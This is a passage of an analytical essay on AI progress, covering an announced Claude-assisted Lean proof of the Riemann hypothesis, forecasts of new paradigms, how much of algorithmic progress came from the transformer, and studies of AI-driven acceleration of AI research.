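Byrnes mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that people can miss a simple idea for a long time. He wrote that nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, but that this did not mean the proof had to be complicated. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model.

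The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that both versions passed every check. The original length was a poor guide to the depth of the ideas. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge guessed most of that length was unnecessary.

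So far mathematicians have simplified the outline more than the hardest step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the argument in three sentences but divides it into fourteen components. It places the difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a related estimate but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. By early December, the example did not support the suggestion that there had been a simple proof to find, though mathematicians had had only two weeks to simplify the announced one. The proof's complexity also can't settle whether intelligence has a simple core.

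The result bears more on Byrnes's view of language models. He expected them to help in the search for a new paradigm only in the way search engines and programming software do, and he did not think they would become good enough to work as researchers. Alpöge has said that he guided the work to the right setting but Claude far outpaced him near the end. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI".

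That extension is plausible but uncertain. A computer can check each step of a proof exactly, whereas testing a new learning algorithm may take an expensive training run. Alpöge also knew exactly which statement to prove, and nobody can state the missing idea about intelligence that precisely. Even so, a model that contributed this much to the most famous problem in mathematics is more than a convenient tool. Byrnes had written that he would worry about the new paradigm even if language models discovered it. But if they did, several companies with similar models might discover it at about the same time, which would make a large lead for one project less likely.

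### When might a new paradigm arrive?

Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs another breakthrough. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, as prominent skeptics of language models. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model, and Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. But Byrnes estimated in 2025 that over 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance saw language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, though many would admit, if asked, that important changes in method were possible. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky made what he called a wild guess that AI would surpass humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, which leaves room for both views.

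Alexander argues that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects a typical wait of nine more years for an idea of that size. The rule follows if the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. When the last breakthrough is *a* years old, the chance that the next arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *a*). For the transformer, *a* is 9, which gives a 25 percent chance within three years and 50 percent within nine. For an idea as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *a* is 16, and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little more than five years.

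The same formula leaves a 10 percent chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 81 years. The estimate also depends heavily on which past advance is used for comparison. If AGI needs an advance as basic as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, a is about 70, and the chance takes more than 20 years to reach 25 percent. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the formula predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will increasingly help them. But even if an idea as large as the transformer arrives on schedule, it may not be the one AGI requires. Byrnes, who uses no formula, guesses 5 to 25 years.

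Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. In the past, he argues, new methods kept progress going when old ones could no longer turn extra compute into better results. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the leading companies will not risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about, and progress will resume where it left off. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and the large computers now exist.

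Those computers are also a reason to expect a jump. If a new method were far more efficient than language models and a company could immediately run it in a huge data center, capability might rise well above the trend. Alexander's forecast is most likely to hold if the next method is only modestly better when companies adopt it. Byrnes expects a gain of a thousandfold or more, from researchers working on small, obscure models. Large discontinuities are rare, which favors Alexander's forecast but doesn't rule out the exception Byrnes expects.

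### If the missing piece comes late

Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Christiano that an idea developers could add to existing systems might cause a larger jump the later it arrived. When early humans began to think in a general way, they could not write code, do precise arithmetic or access the contents of their own memories. An AI could have all these abilities before it became general. It might also reach superhuman strength at Go after a day of playing against itself. The system could therefore be formidable even if its general reasoning started out crude. The Riemann proof makes this easier to imagine than it was in 2021.

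AI Impacts examined a similar argument about uneven skills. To replace a person, a machine must be adequate at every part of the job, so by the time it manages the hardest part it may be far better than people at the rest. The group answered that people rarely wait until a machine can do the whole job before using it for some parts. Drivers already let computers navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. The group made an exception for abilities that people cannot use separately. A human driver cannot make use of a computer's quick reactions if the computer cannot drive safely.

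The exception could cover much of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Mathematicians can already use an AI's skill at proofs, so a missing piece would add less to mathematics than a comparison with unaided AI suggests. But where people still have to choose the problems and correct the plans, they limit how fast the work goes. An AI that could do those things itself could suddenly work at the speed of its hardware. This kind of jump requires a core that developers can attach to a language model, but Byrnes's brain-like AI would start from random connections and have to learn its skills from scratch.

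## Did language models advance through a few large ideas or many small ones?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn compared some of the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky made in 2008 with what had happened since, asking whose believers would have been more surprised. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc. Hanson did better on sharing improvements, because developers have largely settled on the transformer, and an improvement to it helps many kinds of AI. He also did better on compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, but progress since 2012 had depended on far more compute than that. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson's record was a little better overall.

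The number of insights was harder to score. Yudkowsky had suggested that human-level AI was about ten insights away, with perhaps only one or two of them important. 1a3orn sided with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways instead of a few big ones. A reader objected that the main idea of the transformer is very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mostly in its compute and the engineering needed to use it. The reader added that the first system to reach a new level often contains many fixes that developers later remove. Another commenter split the dispute into several questions, favoring Hanson's view that many people would make the improvements and Yudkowsky's view that the finished AI would have an elegant design.

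Altman's comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 doesn't settle the question, because both models are transformers and the comparison leaves out whatever the transformer itself contributed.

### How much is an idea worth?

Researchers can measure an idea by how much compute it saves. If an old method uses an amount of compute C to train a model, and a new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, later revised) treats it as a function of C, because some innovations are scale-dependent and help more in larger training runs.

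Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models and found that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach's team ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), replacing one modern component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which reflects how badly it predicts text.

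Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the steps that keep the network's signals at a stable size improved it by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

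The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model lost only a factor of 1.33, although the losses from reverting each one separately multiply to 3.55. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move from an older design to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Published estimates for changes they did not test give further factors of 2 for networks that use only some of their parts for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting up text. Multiplying these together brings the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

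### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text in order and carries information forward. They trained both at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. By contrast, a modern transformer and one built from older components improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the advantage from refinements since 2017 changed little with scale.

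A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most new compute into size. Under their formula, ten times more compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute.

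Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain over an LSTM. Because gains multiply, each one's share of the total has to be calculated with logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
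| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, and log(1,300)/log(3,360) is about 0.88, so two changes account for about 88 percent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct. One idea, the transformer, accounts for most of that. By this measure, progress was heavily concentrated in a few large advances, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

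The exact figure is less certain than the general pattern. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves to more than 50,000 times as much computation. When the researchers made the difference in slope between the two curves 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to almost 36,000 times. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

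The reconstructed total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000. If Ho's estimate is right and small improvements make up the whole difference, the share of the two large changes falls from 88 to 72 percent. Better data probably explains part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of public datasets and model recipes from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold, at 10¹⁹ operations. They judged the models by ten relatively easy benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks. The data improved because people collected more of it and kept finding better ways to filter it. Since the comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared, this suggests that progress in the years after a large idea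 looks much more like what Hanson described.

### Did scaling favor certain ideas?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past innovations favored large training runs but offer another explanation. Developers were increasing their compute at the time, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale and little reason to look for ones that improved small runs.

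The paper describes an extreme form of dependence on scale with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there is not enough compute to use the better methods, but doubling T as well raises it to 400. If AI works this way, someone with a brilliant idea but little compute gains almost nothing. But if methods favor scale only because developers wanted methods that do, an AI working with a fixed amount of compute might find a different kind of idea. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because developers never stopped scaling long enough to reveal what they would have found with fixed compute.

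The difference matters to Byrnes, whose brain-like algorithm would have to work on a single gaming GPU. The transformer isn't a precedent for that, since its advantage was smallest in small runs. Ideas that help most in large runs are also hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even look worse than existing ones until somebody tries them in a large run.

### What private methods add

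While Gundlach and colleagues studied methods that anyone could use, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for private ones in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Their "secret sauce" is a developer's own efficiency advantage, not a hidden core of intelligence, and may come from better data or engineering. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects.

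Their regression predicts the logarithm of a model's odds of answering correctly, after adjusting for guesses. It adds up the effects of compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remainder to the individual model. Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30 percent, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 85 percent, an increase of 2.5 in the log odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 10 to the power 3.7. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log odds, so compute alone would have added 3.7 × 0.79, or 2.9. Methods that spread across the whole field added 0.7 and company advantages 0.3. The part specific to each model subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

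Mertens and colleagues conclude from calculations like this that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They had to rely on outside estimates of compute for several private models, but the pattern held when they left those models out.

Private methods mattered more below the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. But efficiency also varied widely within companies. After accounting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. A company with a single breakthrough could presumably use it on all its models, so this variation suggests that efficiency depended on many choices about data and training.

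The result at the frontier is consistent with the finding about the transformer. Transformers already dominated the field when the data begin, so the regression cannot measure how much the design contributed. Compute explains most of the difference between developers who already had the same large idea.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers added the ten models back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

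Later measurements suggest that reasoning training was a sizable advance, but a much smaller one than the transformer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that it was equivalent to using about ten times more compute in pretraining, a model's initial training on text, although reasoning models also cost more to run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had about the same loss after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

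Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers had not focused on in training. The group also notes that, over the same few months, companies increased both reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering. Some of the gain that people attribute to one idea may therefore come from several changes.

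### Why the transformer gave no lasting lead

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The transformer met the first two of the four conditions for a local jump, because it applied widely and one group had it first. It didn't meet the other two, because rivals could copy it from the paper and most of its value appeared only as training runs grew.

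Secrecy would have helped Google, but perhaps less than the transformer's share of total progress suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training about 77 times more efficient at 2017 levels of compute. They also cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year. A rival without the transformer could have made up that disadvantage with about three years of normal growth in compute. The later gain of 352 times would have taken a little more than four years to match. These would be long leads in business, but both are well below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted.

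Growing compute also made the payoff from large ideas look smooth. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models with the same modern transformer design. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of their training methods appears to improve by about 63 percent a year, but measured against a simpler transformer, it doesn't improve at all, because only the scale changes. A steady trend in efficiency is therefore weak evidence for many small ideas, since one large idea and a growing compute budget can produce the same trend.

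The spread of reasoning training may show how long a less public idea can keep one company ahead. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and led the field for a while. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025 and then caught up. If reasoning training caused both accelerations, OpenAI's advantage lasted roughly a year.

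### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky predicted more confidently in 2008 that AIs would make sudden gains of their own once they could do AI theory. The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

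METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

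This is faster progress, not a jump. A company that makes 1.9 years of progress in one year ends up 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, and would need about eleven years at that pace to get ten years ahead. The result also doesn't show that AIs can do AI theory in Yudkowsky's sense, which meant being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook. METR measured a company in which people and AIs work together, so the jump Yudkowsky predicted could still come later. But AI was already speeding up research before it could do the whole job, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about weaker early versions.

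The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. nostalgebraist suspects METR mostly observed Anthropic adopting reasoning training later than OpenAI did. That would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would already be part of the comparison. METR agrees that other factors probably played a part in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance has mattered more since then. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

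*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that progress has sped up at OpenAI too, where the models' prediction error on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods both reduce this error, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the improvement came from new ideas.

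Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether such gains could reinforce themselves without more people or compute. They calculated that each additional point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in their productivity around the time Opus 4.8 was released. That is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers consider the engineers' figure too high, but they think the gain per point is rising, so AI could pass the threshold later.

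An AI working with fixed compute would also lose the part of past progress that came from using scale-dependent ideas in larger and larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for runaway improvement, but probably not by much. He thinks that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to inflate the results much.

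It is also unclear whether AIs will mostly find small improvements or large ones. In July 2026, METR researchers tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer.

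Then in October, one contestant's idea sped up training more than years of small changes had. Those changes, many of them worth less than 1 percent, had reduced the training time from 214.2 to 39.9 seconds, a speedup of 5.4 times. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reduced it to 6.7 seconds, a further speedup of 6 times, by giving the model hints based on short sequences of text. We can't tell from the contest whether the idea would help a large model.
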